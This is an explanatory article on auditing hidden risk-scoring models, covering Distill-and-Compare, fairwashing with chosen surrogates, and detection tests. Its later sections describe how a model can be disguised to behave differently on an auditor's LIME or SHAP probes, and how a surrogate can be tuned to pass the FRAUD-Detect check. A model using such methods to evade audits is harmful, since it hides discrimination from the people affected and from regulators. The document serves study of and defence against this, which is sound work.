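# Fairwashing, manipulated explanations and Sarah Tan's Distill-and-Compare audits

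## How Distill-and-Compare audits a hidden scoring model

Courts, police departments and lenders use risk scores to rank people by how likely they are to commit another crime, be involved in a shooting or default on a loan. Many of these scores come from black-box models, meaning outsiders can see the outputs but not the inner workings, often because the owner keeps the formula secret. To learn how such a model treats different groups, an auditor can build and study a surrogate model, which is a simpler, readable model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. The auditor can learn little from the surrogate unless it has high fidelity, meaning it reproduces those outputs closely. Researchers measure fidelity as the share of matching decisions or, for numerical outputs, as the error in the surrogate's scores. It also matters who builds the surrogate, because a company can show the public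 one that is fairer than the model it explains, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

A common measure of unfairness in this field is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share who receive the positive decision. If a lender approves 70 percent of men and 55 percent of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The measure does not account for why the shares differ.

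Sarah Tan is a statistician with a doctorate from Cornell University and, according to Salesforce's profile page *Sarah Tan*, the company's Director of Responsible AI. Her doctoral research was on explaining models that people cannot read directly. In *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models*, she argued that a readable model can reveal biases nobody had thought to look for. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, applied that idea to a common problem. Auditors can often obtain a model's scores, sometimes through a public records request, but they don't have the model or its training data and cannot submit new cases to it. They therefore cannot alter a person's race or sex to see whether the score changes, or use explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered inputs.

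### The audit step by step

The auditor starts with the audit data, a set of records that give each person's risk score, some of their features and what happened afterwards. These records don't have to be the ones the owner used to train the model, and they may lack some of the features the model uses.

Before any training, the auditor checks the scale of the scores. Two models are hard to compare if one predicts a number from 0 to 500 and the other a probability, so Tan and colleagues wanted scores that rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it does not). Two of their four scores already did. The Chicago police score's relation to the log-odds was nearly flat below 350 and then bent sharply upwards, perhaps because the police had stretched the scale after training or because the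 audit data differed from the training data. For that score and for the loan grades of Lending Club, an online lender, they fitted a curve that straightens the relation and used the transformed scores instead. The curve always rises and is the same for everyone, so it cannot change the order in which the model ranks people.

Next comes model distillation, a technique that engineers first used to compress a large, slow model (the teacher) into a small, fast one (the student) by training the student on the teacher's outputs. Here the hidden model is the teacher, and its outputs are already in the records. The student, which Tan and colleagues call the mimic model, learns to make the average squared error on the scores as small as possible:

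$$\frac{(s_1-m_1)^2+(s_2-m_2)^2+\dots+(s_N-m_N)^2}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $s_1$ the risk score of the first person, $m_1$ the mimic model's estimate of that score, and so on down the list.

The auditor then trains another model on the same people and features to predict the real outcomes instead of the scores. The auditor fits this outcome model with the usual log-likelihood criterion for yes-or-no outcomes, which rewards giving high probability to what happened. Since the hidden model was meant to predict those outcomes, the outcome model serves as a benchmark for how much weight each feature should have.

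Comparing the two requires a class of model in which comparison means something. Two decision trees can split on different features in a different order, and no obvious subtraction turns one into the other. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues also rejected trees as unstable, because the instability could itself look like bias. They chose a transparent model, one whose use of each feature a person can read off directly: the generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or iGAM. Its form is

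$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the expected value of the quantity the model predicts, and the function $g$ leaves scores unchanged but converts probabilities to log-odds. The constant $h_0$ is a baseline. Each $h_i(x_i)$ is the contribution of a single feature, such as age. It can take any shape, and the auditor can plot it as a curve. Each $h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$ is the extra contribution of a pair of features, which the auditor can plot as a heat map. Fitting many small decision trees produces these shapes.

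Both models are additive, so we can compare them by subtracting one feature contribution from the other. If $sh_i(x_i)$ is a feature's contribution in the mimic model and $oh_i(x_i)$ is its contribution in the outcome model, then $sh_i(x_i)-oh_i(x_i)$ is the disagreement at that value of the feature. A positive difference at age 19 would mean that the scoring model assigns more risk to being 19 than the outcomes justify.

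Some of that disagreement will be noise. Tan and colleagues therefore trained both models many times over on the same random splits of the data and measured how much the contributions moved from split to split. From this they built a 95 percent confidence interval:

$$\overline{sh_i-oh_i}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(sh_i)+\mathrm{Var}(oh_i)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(sh_i,oh_i)}$$

The covariance term accounts for the two models' tendency to err together, since they learn from the same people. The variance estimate is deliberately high, which makes false alarms rarer. But each interval covers only one value of one feature, such as age 50, so an auditor who scans whole curves for gaps makes many comparisons at once, which makes false alarms more likely.

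### Two checks against known answers

Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores whose construction they knew at least in part. The easier test used records of street stops by the New York police. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff had proposed a simple score for the chance that a stopped person has a weapon. It gives three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one point for signs of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. Tan's team applied this formula to 126,457 stops from 2012, with 40 features each, and trained a mimic model on the result. The model recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a coefficient of zero. This is encouraging, but the test was very easy because the formula is additive and the data include every feature it uses.

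The other test used a real score from the Chicago Police Department's "Strategic Subject" list, which rated people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department published the arrest data behind the list, covering 2012 to 2016. The data include 16 features, and the department says its model used eight of them. The mimic model was given all 16, but it put weight on those eight and almost none on the others, which include race and sex. The unused features carried signal in the outcome model, so a lack of information doesn't explain their low weight in the mimic model. The audit's result matches the department's statement about which features it used, but nobody outside the department could check that statement independently.

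Tan and colleagues deliberately include race and sex in the mimic model, even where the hidden model leaves them out. They argue that dropping race from a model does not remove bias, because income, education and other features correlated with race can still bias its scores. They are too generous in treating a flat race curve in the mimic model as a sign that the scores are free of race bias. If a score rises with arrests, and police arrest one group more often, the mimic model will attribute the difference to arrests and the race curve will be flat, even though the demographic parity gap may be wide.

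### What the audit found in COMPAS

The case that drew most attention was COMPAS, a proprietary score that Northpointe (now equivant) sells to American courts and jails to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The audit data came from the news organisation ProPublica. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. Scores run from 1 to 10, and most of the analysis defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Tan's team used 6,172 defendants and six features.

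The raw disparity in these data is large. By ProPublica's counts, 41 percent of Black defendants and 65 percent of white defendants received a low score (1 to 4), a demographic parity gap of 24 points if a low score is the positive decision. Distill-and-Compare tests more narrowly whether the scores depend on race, age or sex more than the outcomes warrant, after accounting for the other recorded features.

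The mimic and outcome models agreed over most of the range of prior offences. Tan and colleagues take such agreement as evidence that the mimic model is faithful, and therefore that differences elsewhere are meaningful. On age, the models agreed between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, the mimic model predicted low risk, whereas the outcome model predicted higher risk than at any other age. The models also differed above 70, although in the earlier version of the paper the team had judged that there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion about that range.

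The mimic model rated African American defendants as higher risk than the outcome model did, and white defendants as lower risk. The outcomes are measured by arrests, so if past discrimination has inflated arrests of Black people, they are skewed in the same direction as the score and the comparison understates the problem. The mimic model also rated women as higher risk and men as lower risk than the outcome model did. ProPublica had found disparities in the same directions using logistic regression on the same sample. After adjustment for prior crimes, later reoffending and age, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and women were 19.4 percent more likely than men. Because both analyses use the same limited set of features, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

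Tan and colleagues offered four possible explanations for the gaps and did not claim to know which was right:

- Some groups are scarce in the data. Only 3 percent of the records belong to people aged 18 to 20, 0.5 percent to people over 70 and 19 percent to women, so any model will learn about them poorly.
- Northpointe may have kept its formula simple at extreme values. Above 70 the outcome model's intervals are much wider than the mimic's, as one would expect if real outcomes vary a lot there and the formula ignores the variation.
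- COMPAS may have a different form from an iGAM. The researchers saw strong interactions between very young age and sex, charge degree and length of stay. A formula without interactions might have to lower the risk of all 18-year-olds in order to lower it for some.
- COMPAS may use features that the audit data lack, and those may interact with the recorded ones.

### Missing features and poor fidelity

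Only the last of these came with its own test. Suppose the audit data omit a feature that the hidden model uses and that also helps to predict reoffending, such as drug history. The mimic model will then mispredict the scores of people with a drug history, and the outcome model will mispredict whether they reoffend. The two models' errors should therefore be correlated across people. If they aren't, the audit data probably don't omit an important feature.

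The table gives the 95 percent interval for that Pearson correlation, along with the mimic model's root mean squared error for three classes of student model. The error is in points on each score's own scale.

| Score (scale) | Linear model | iGAM with interactions | Random forest | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
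| Chicago police (0–500) | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Stop-and-Frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

COMPAS is the only score whose interval is clearly above zero. The correlation is small, and in principle it could also arise if iGAMs were too inflexible to capture either the scores or the outcomes. The random forest, a far more flexible model built from many decision trees, suggests otherwise, since it copied COMPAS no better. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training set to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Missing features remain the most likely cause.

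Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) later counted the missing items in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, using Northpointe's documentation to identify the questionnaire items behind each part of the score. For general recidivism, they could compute all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

An error of 2 points is large on a ten-point scale. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.8, so an auditor who guessed the average for everybody would miss by about 2.8 points. The best mimic model accounts for only about half of the variance in COMPAS scores, and the audit can't show what drives the other half. The test for missing features detects only those that help to predict the outcome, so it would miss a feature that changes the score but has no bearing on reoffending. This matters in an audit of bias,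 because an irrelevant feature that raises some people's scores is just what the auditor would want to find.

### What the audit relies on

The COMPAS curves are therefore leads for an investigation, as Tan and colleagues present them. A gap between the two models is evidence about the hidden model only to the extent that the mimic model is faithful and the outcome model accurate, and only if the audit data contain the features that matter. The interpretation is more secure for Lending Club, where the test gave no sign of missing features. The outcome model showed markedly higher risk for mortgage holders on loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, and the mimic model showed a much weaker version of the same pattern. Tan's team suggest that the company updated its model with a lag.

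The method also depends on the records being genuine. ProPublica got the COMPAS scores from a sheriff's office that used them, without going through the vendor. The Chicago police and Lending Club published their own data. If either had released scores other than the ones it acted on, the mimic model would have closely reproduced the published scores, and the auditor could not have detected the difference from the fit. In all four cases, however, the model's owner cannot choose the surrogate. The auditor trains both models on the same records and features, and picks the mimic model for its closeness to the scores.

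## Fairwashing: a surrogate fairer than the model it explains

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario in which the company chooses the surrogate. Some customers, whom the paper calls the suing group, suspect that a model has treated them unfairly and demand to know how it reached its decisions. The company wants to keep the model secret, so it gives them or their auditor a surrogate instead. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that European data protection law requires explanations of important automated decisions but does not define what makes an explanation valid. A dishonest company can therefore pick the surrogate that makes it look best.

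### Why equally faithful surrogates can differ in fairness

A simple model can rarely copy a complicated one exactly. Many different surrogates will disagree with the original model on about the same number of decisions, but for different people. Fidelity measures how many decisions differ, regardless of whom they affect.

A hypothetical lender's model approves 300 of the 500 applicants in group A and 200 of the 500 in group B, a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Two surrogates each agree with the model on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so both have a fidelity of 95 percent. The first refuses 25 people in group A whom the model approved, and approves 25 people in group B whom the model refused. It therefore approves 275 and 225 people, which reduces the gap to 0.10. The second surrogate's mismatches cancel out within each group. In group A it refuses 13 people whom the model approved and approves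 13 whom the model refused, and in group B it does the same with 12 and 12. It still approves 300 and 200 people, so its gap is 0.20.

When the groups are equal in size, a surrogate with fidelity $f$ can change the gap by up to $2(1-f)$. That is 0.10 at 95 percent fidelity and 0.20 at 90 percent, enough to erase this lender's gap. The gap can change more when one group is small. If group B had 100 of the 1,000 applicants, 50 mismatches in that group could change its approval rate by 50 percentage points.

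A readable model may not reach these arithmetic limits, because it can't choose people one by one and has to separate the right applicants from the rest with a few rules.

### The first experiments

Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on two datasets. Adult Income holds records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica's recidivism data covers 6,167 people. They trained a random forest on each dataset to serve as the black box, so the second experiment concerns their own model, not the COMPAS score. They set aside part of the data as the suing group and generated many candidate surrogates in the form of rule lists (if-then rules applied in order). They then chose the most faithful candidate among those with at most half the black box's gap.

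The gaps below are between men and women for Adult Income and between white and other defendants for ProPublica. For comparison, the last column shows the calculated gap that would remain if someone flipped the same share of the black box's decisions at random. Random flips pull both groups' approval rates towards 50 percent, so they narrow a gap even without being designed to.

| Data | Black-box gap | Surrogate's gap | Surrogate's fidelity | Gap after random flips |
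|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 | 0.11 |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 | 0.08 |

The Adult Income result does demonstrate fairwashing, since the surrogate hides more than half of the gap and random errors would have hidden less than a fifth. The ProPublica result is weak evidence, because that surrogate differs from the black box on one decision in four, and random errors would have narrowed the gap about as much. An auditor who asked for the surrogate's fidelity would have good reason to reject it.

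The surrogates also misrepresented how much sex and race influenced the black boxes' predictions. Aïvodji and colleagues ran the black boxes and their surrogates through FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's predictions. Sex fell from second in the Adult Income black box to last in its surrogate, and race fell from fifth in the ProPublica black box to thirteenth in its surrogate.

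A company has an even easier task when one person complains, because the surrogate then has to reproduce only a single decision, so checking its fidelity offers almost no protection. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had rejected, and measured the gap among the tenth of the suing group most similar to each of them. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave her the same answer as the black box and had no gap among her neighbours. For 285 Black defendants in the ProPublica data, they found rule lists with at most half the black box's gap.

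### New people, new models and the Rashomon set

A fairwashed surrogate might be caught by testing it on people the company didn't consider when choosing it. The 2019 experiments gave some support for this, since fidelity was slightly lower outside the suing group. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They used four datasets: Adult Income, COMPAS, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and the records of Taiwanese credit card users. On each, they trained four kinds of black box, including a neural network and a random forest, and measured unfairness in four ways, including the demographic parity gap.

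For every combination of black box and fairness measure, they found a logistic regression surrogate (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability) with less than half the black box's unfairness. The surrogates' fidelity was above 92 percent on Adult Income, 96 percent on the marketing data, 81 percent on COMPAS and 90 percent on the credit card data. Surrogates trained without any fairness target were only slightly more faithful. The credit card result matters least because those black boxes had demographic parity gaps of 0.02 to 0.03, so halving them hides little more than one percentage point. COMPAS is again the hardest case for the company, though the surrogates did better than in 2019. Randomly flipping 19 percent of the black box's predictions would also give 81 percent fidelity, but it would leave 62 percent of the demographic parity gap.

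These surrogates showed a similar balance of fidelity and fairness on people outside the suing group, so a second test group would expose only the minority whose fidelity drops sharply. Many also worked for other black boxes. On Adult Income, a surrogate that matched a neural network on 95 percent of decisions matched the other three black boxes on 93 to 95 percent. This is to be expected if models trained on the same data mostly agree with one another, but it means a company could keep using the same misleading explanation after updating its model. For some pairs of models, however, the surrogate no longer met the fairness target.

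Since fidelity did not separate honest surrogates from manipulated ones, Aïvodji and colleagues turned to the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a class that perform about equally well on the same task. Here the task is to copy the black box:

$$R=\{\,f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le(1+\tau)\,L(f^*)\,\}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is a class of readable models, such as all logistic regressions on the given features. $L(f)$ is the loss, which measures how badly $f$ copies the black box, $f^*$ is a reference surrogate such as the most faithful one, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The researchers searched this set for the lowest and highest gaps. If even the fairest member has a gap close to the black box's, the company has no surrogate that looks much fairer than the black box. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the results above. A wider range means a company has more opportunity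 to fairwash, but it is not evidence that the company has done so.

### Comparing the errors group by group

An auditor who has the suing group's decisions, and knows each person's demographic group, can measure the demographic parity gap without a surrogate. In the lending example, she can count 300 approvals in one demographic group and 200 in the other. Fairwashing therefore mainly threatens people who never see the pooled decisions, and people who want to know the reasons for a gap as well as its size.

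A discrepancy between the two gaps doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest surrogate can understate a gap by accident. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test, FRAUD-Detect, meant to distinguish deliberate understatement from accidental. It needs only the black box's recorded decisions and the surrogate's predictions for the same people. For each group, the auditor computes the surrogate's true-positive rate $T$ (the share of people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves) and its false-positive rate $F$ (the share of people refused by the black box whom the surrogate approves).

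In the lending example, the surrogate with the gap of 0.10 has $T = 275/300 = 0.92$ and $F = 0$ in group A. In group B it has $T = 1$ and $F = 25/300 = 0.08$. Its errors run in opposite directions: everyone it gets wrong in group A loses an approval, and everyone it gets wrong in group B gains one. Shamsabadi and colleagues look for this pattern by comparing the groups' rates with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

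$$D=\sum_{r} r_A\ln\frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

The sum runs over four rates $r$ ($T$, $F$, $1-T$ and $1-F$), and the subscripts mark the group. $D$ is zero when the surrogate errs at the same rates in both groups. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

The team tried this on COMPAS, Adult Income and the bank marketing data, and the divergence generally rose as they made the fairwashing stronger. In one COMPAS case, halving the gap of a decision tree that copied a random forest quadrupled the divergence. The average divergence for the same pairing rose less, from 0.149 with 5 percent fairwashing to 0.227 with 50 percent, and the runs varied enough for the two to overlap. On the marketing data, decision trees that copied one of the black boxes had nearly the same average divergence in both conditions (0.035 and 0.034).

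They also considered a company that knows about the test and looks for the fairest surrogate that will pass it. For a COMPAS black box with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 gave no protection, because the company could present a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107. The company could therefore still hide half of its gap, although Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that the test is robust. An auditor using the stricter threshold would also flag many surrogates with little fairwashing, since logistic regression surrogates of the same black box averaged a divergence of 0.101 with only 5 percent fairwashing.

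Surrogates can also be less faithful to the model for some groups than for others when nobody has manipulated them. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the fidelity of four common explanation methods on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed by up to 7 percent between groups, and for some disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below average.

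### Is fairwashing impossible to avoid?

Shamsabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem that no one can completely eliminate fairwashing if the black box has a demographic parity gap. They mean that a surrogate will always understate the gap, whatever its maker intends. The theorem needs a condition that their statement leaves out.

Let $p$ be the share of a group that the black box approves. The surrogate approves a share $T$ of those people and a share $F$ of the rest, so its approval rate in the group is

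$$Tp+F(1-p)=F+(T-F)\,p$$

Now suppose that $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's removes the first term and leaves

$$\text{surrogate's gap}=(T-F)\times\text{black box's gap}$$

$T-F$ equals 1 only for a perfect copy, so any imperfect surrogate with equal error rates in both groups understates the gap. This happens because the group with more approvals has more of them to lose, and the group with more refusals has more people who can gain approval. With $T = 0.95$ and $F = 0.05$, the lender's surrogate would approve 295 and 205 people, a gap of 0.18.

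If the surrogate's error rates differ between the groups, the gap need not shrink. The second surrogate in the lending example is imperfect, but its gap is still exactly 0.20. Its true-positive rates are 0.957 in group A and 0.940 in group B, its false-positive rates are 0.065 and 0.040, and these differences offset the shrinkage. The theorem's proof includes the terms that allow this, but sets them to zero before showing that the gap must shrink. The result therefore holds for imperfect surrogates with equal error rates in both groups, but not for imperfect surrogates in general.

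Balagopalan and colleagues prove a relation that covers every case. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let a person's signed error be the surrogate's decision minus the black box's. Then

$$\text{surrogate's gap}-\text{black box's gap}=\text{mean signed error in A}-\text{mean signed error in B}$$

The surrogate reproduces the model's gap between the two groups if and only if its mean signed error is the same in both. It can make many mistakes and still reproduce the gap, as long as they cancel out within each group or shift both groups equally.

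The table applies this to four surrogates for the imaginary lender. In the error columns, "lost" counts people the black box approves but the surrogate refuses, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Surrogate | Errors in A | Errors in B | Fidelity | Gap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in opposite directions | 25 lost, 0 gained | 0 lost, 25 gained | 95% | 0.10 | infinite |
| Equal error rates | 15 lost, 10 gained | 10 lost, 15 gained | 95% | 0.18 | 0 |
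| Errors that cancel | 13 lost, 13 gained | 12 lost, 12 gained | 95% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Equal error rates, low fidelity | 75 lost, 50 gained | 50 lost, 75 gained | 75% | 0.10 | 0 |

The first divergence is infinite because nobody in group B loses an approval, which puts a zero in the denominator. FRAUD-Detect would miss the surrogate in the last row, which halves the gap just as the first one does but has zero divergence because it errs equally often in both groups. To catch it, an auditor would have to require high fidelity as well as similar error rates. The 2019 ProPublica surrogate had a fidelity of 0.748, about the same as the last row's, so a company could have halved the apparent gap at that fidelity without the test detecting it.

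### Limits of detection after the fact

Recent work gives little reason to expect a better detector soon. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines statements of what would have changed a decision. A lender might tell a woman that she needed a higher income without mentioning that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. Many such statements can be true at once, so the lender can choose among them much as a company chooses among surrogates.

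In one test by Hinns and colleagues on Adult Income, an auditor knew the model, the method and the stated rule for choosing explanations, but the provider was secretly avoiding any explanation that involved sex, marital status or relationship. The first ten explanations were all consistent with the stated rule, and only 8 of the first 100 revealed the manipulation. Another test compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the explanations that left out sensitive features changed fewer features on average, so they looked better by a common measure of quality. Even an auditor who can reproduce every explanation doesn't know which other runs the provider tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries fix the method, settings and selection rule in advance, and rely less on detecting manipulation afterwards. For audits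 that examine a model's decisions directly, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) similarly find in *Fairness Auditing* that checking more decisions reduces a company's room to manipulate but doesn't eliminate it.

### What changes when the auditor trains the surrogate

In Distill-and-Compare, Tan and colleagues train the mimic model themselves, so the company has no opportunity to offer a fairer one. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues neither tested their attack on this method nor cited it, so how far their findings apply to it can only be inferred.

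Including race as a feature gives the mimic model another safeguard. If its scores for Black defendants were half a point too low on average, raising the contribution of race for that group by half a point would reduce the squared error. A model that minimises squared error therefore has a mean signed error of zero in every racial group. By Balagopalan and colleagues' relation, the difference in average score between groups is then the same in the mimic model as in the black box, even for COMPAS, where the mimic model's errors are large. The match is exact only for the best possible fit on the training records, and it applies to average scores, not to the share of people above a cut-off.

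Fidelity matters more for the curves that Tan's team interpret. Two mimic models can have the same overall difference between racial groups, but one may attribute it mostly to race and the other mostly to prior arrests or another correlated feature. If both copy the scores about equally well, an auditor can't use fidelity to choose between them. The confidence intervals in Distill-and-Compare don't cover other models in the Rashomon set, which may be large for COMPAS because the fit is poor. An auditor could search for the lowest and highest race effects among mimic models with nearly the same error. If the effect keeps its sign throughout that range, the finding doesn't depend on which of these models she trained.

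## Models that answer an auditor's probes differently

An auditor who can query a model can build surrogates from its outputs by repeatedly changing a record, submitting it and noting the result. The company doesn't choose the surrogate, but its model produces every output the surrogate learns from. Many of the records the auditor submits also describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

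LIME and SHAP, the best-known tools of this kind, estimate how much each feature contributed to a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain why a model rated a defendant high-risk, LIME makes many altered copies of his record, called perturbations, and gets the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model (a weighted sum of features) to those outputs and presents the weights as the explanation.

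Formally, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the defendant's record and $z$ is an altered copy. The black box's output for the copy is $f(z)$, and $g(z)$ is the linear model's estimate of that output, so the squared term is the error on that copy. The proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks the more $z$ differs from $x$, because the explanation is meant to describe how the black box behaves near this one defendant. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity, for example by counting the features with nonzero weights, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

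Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its general-purpose version minimises the same kind of weighted error without the complexity penalty. It makes a copy by keeping some of the person's features and replacing the rest with values from a background set of records. If $k$ of the $M$ features keep their values, the copy's weight is

$$\pi_x(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

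With four features, a copy that keeps one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. These weights come from the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds. A copy that keeps none or all of the features has infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up exactly to the difference between this person's output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

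LIME and SHAP both depend on altered copies of records that often look unlike real ones. A copy might combine an age of 19 with 30 prior offences. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) point out in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that LIME can also produce fractional ages when every real age is a whole number. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) plotted COMPAS records and LIME's copies of them in two dimensions, and the two sets were visibly different. A model can therefore decide by race for real people and by something harmless for the copies. The explanation then correctly describes how the model handles the copies, but not how it treats people.

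Checking the explanation's fidelity might not expose this. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring fidelity on the altered copies, where the disguised model's outputs do follow the harmless feature.

### How often the disguise worked

Slack and colleagues used three datasets: ProPublica's COMPAS records, Communities and Crime (census and crime figures for American communities) and German Credit (loan applicants). For each, they started with a model that based its decisions only on a sensitive feature. The COMPAS model rated every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The Communities and Crime model used the white share of the population, and the German Credit model used the applicant's sex. They then disguised each model and explained its decisions on the tenth of the records they had kept for testing. The innocuous features were random values unrelated to race in the first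 two datasets, and loan payments as a share of income in German Credit.

When the disguise used one innocuous feature, LIME wrongly ranked that feature as the most important in 100 percent of the test cases for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, and in 91 percent for German Credit. In one COMPAS example, the disguise changed LIME's weight on race from −0.42 to zero and its weight on the innocuous random feature from zero to 0.42.

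SHAP was harder to mislead. In the table, SHAP counts as misled when the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in its explanation. The last column gives the share of real test cases in which the model disguised to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the original model.

| Data | Records | SHAP misled, one innocuous feature | SHAP misled, two innocuous features | Original decision kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
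| COMPAS | 6,172 | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 85% | not tested | 80% |

Slack and colleagues attribute the lower success with two features to local accuracy, SHAP's requirement that the contributions add up to a fixed total. SHAP tends to spread that total over several features when no single one stands out, so race can still have the largest contribution. The German Credit figures are rough because they come from a tenth of the data, which is only 100 applicants.

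The last column shows that models disguised against LIME made the original decision in every real test case, but those disguised against SHAP changed 9 to 25 percent of decisions. In Communities and Crime, 75 percent of decisions matched the original. A decision based on a random yes-or-no feature would match about half the time by chance, which suggests that the disguised model used the random feature for about half of the real communities. For those communities, SHAP's explanation was right, and the model no longer had the bias that the disguise was meant to hide. The same calculation for COMPAS gives about 18 percent of defendants.

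A company would also need to know which tool the auditor uses. Models disguised against LIME did not work against SHAP, while those disguised against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* with nearly identical results, and then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The disguises worked less well against this combination than against either tool alone, but the team tested only models disguised against LIME or SHAP separately, and a model disguised against the combination might do better.

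The COMPAS model built to fool LIME still had a demographic parity gap of 100 percentage points, so an auditor would have exposed it by counting its decisions by race. The experiments are good evidence that auditors can't certify a model as fair just because its LIME or SHAP explanations show no bias, but weaker evidence that a company could get such a crude bias past a competent audit.

### Detecting the deception

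Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) proposed a defence in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*. The auditor collects real records, queries the model for its decisions on them and uses these as a reference. For any new record, she finds the most similar reference records and compares their decisions with the model's decision on the new one:

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

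$d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to neighbours with a different one. Distances of 1 and 3 give a score of 0.75, so the decision looks normal, while distances of 3 and 1 give 0.25, so it looks out of place. A disguised model should produce many low scores on altered copies, because it decides them on a different basis than it uses for the real records nearby.

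They tested this on the same three datasets, with five disguised models for each tool and the three undisguised models for comparison. They measured how much further the scores fell on altered copies than on real records. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 flagged every disguised model and no undisguised ones. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even an undisguised model's answers to them look odd. An auditor who had to set the threshold in advance could easily miss such a narrow range.

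The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation. She discards copies with suspicious answers, generates new ones until she has enough, and fits the linear model to those. On COMPAS, a disguise that used two innocuous features lowered the correlation between LIME's ranking and the features the model actually used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31. The method worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS reference data, but it still needs real records and many queries. Carmichael and Scheirer tested it on the disguises that Slack's team had published, so a company that knew about the detector might build a disguise that evades it.

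Another approach judges explanations on real records only. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called AXE in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. It takes the features an explanation lists as most important, finds the real records most similar to the person on those features alone, and predicts the model's decision from its decisions on those records. An explanation scores well if these predictions are usually right. If a model decides by race, people of the same race get the same decision, so an explanation that lists race as most important will score close to 1.

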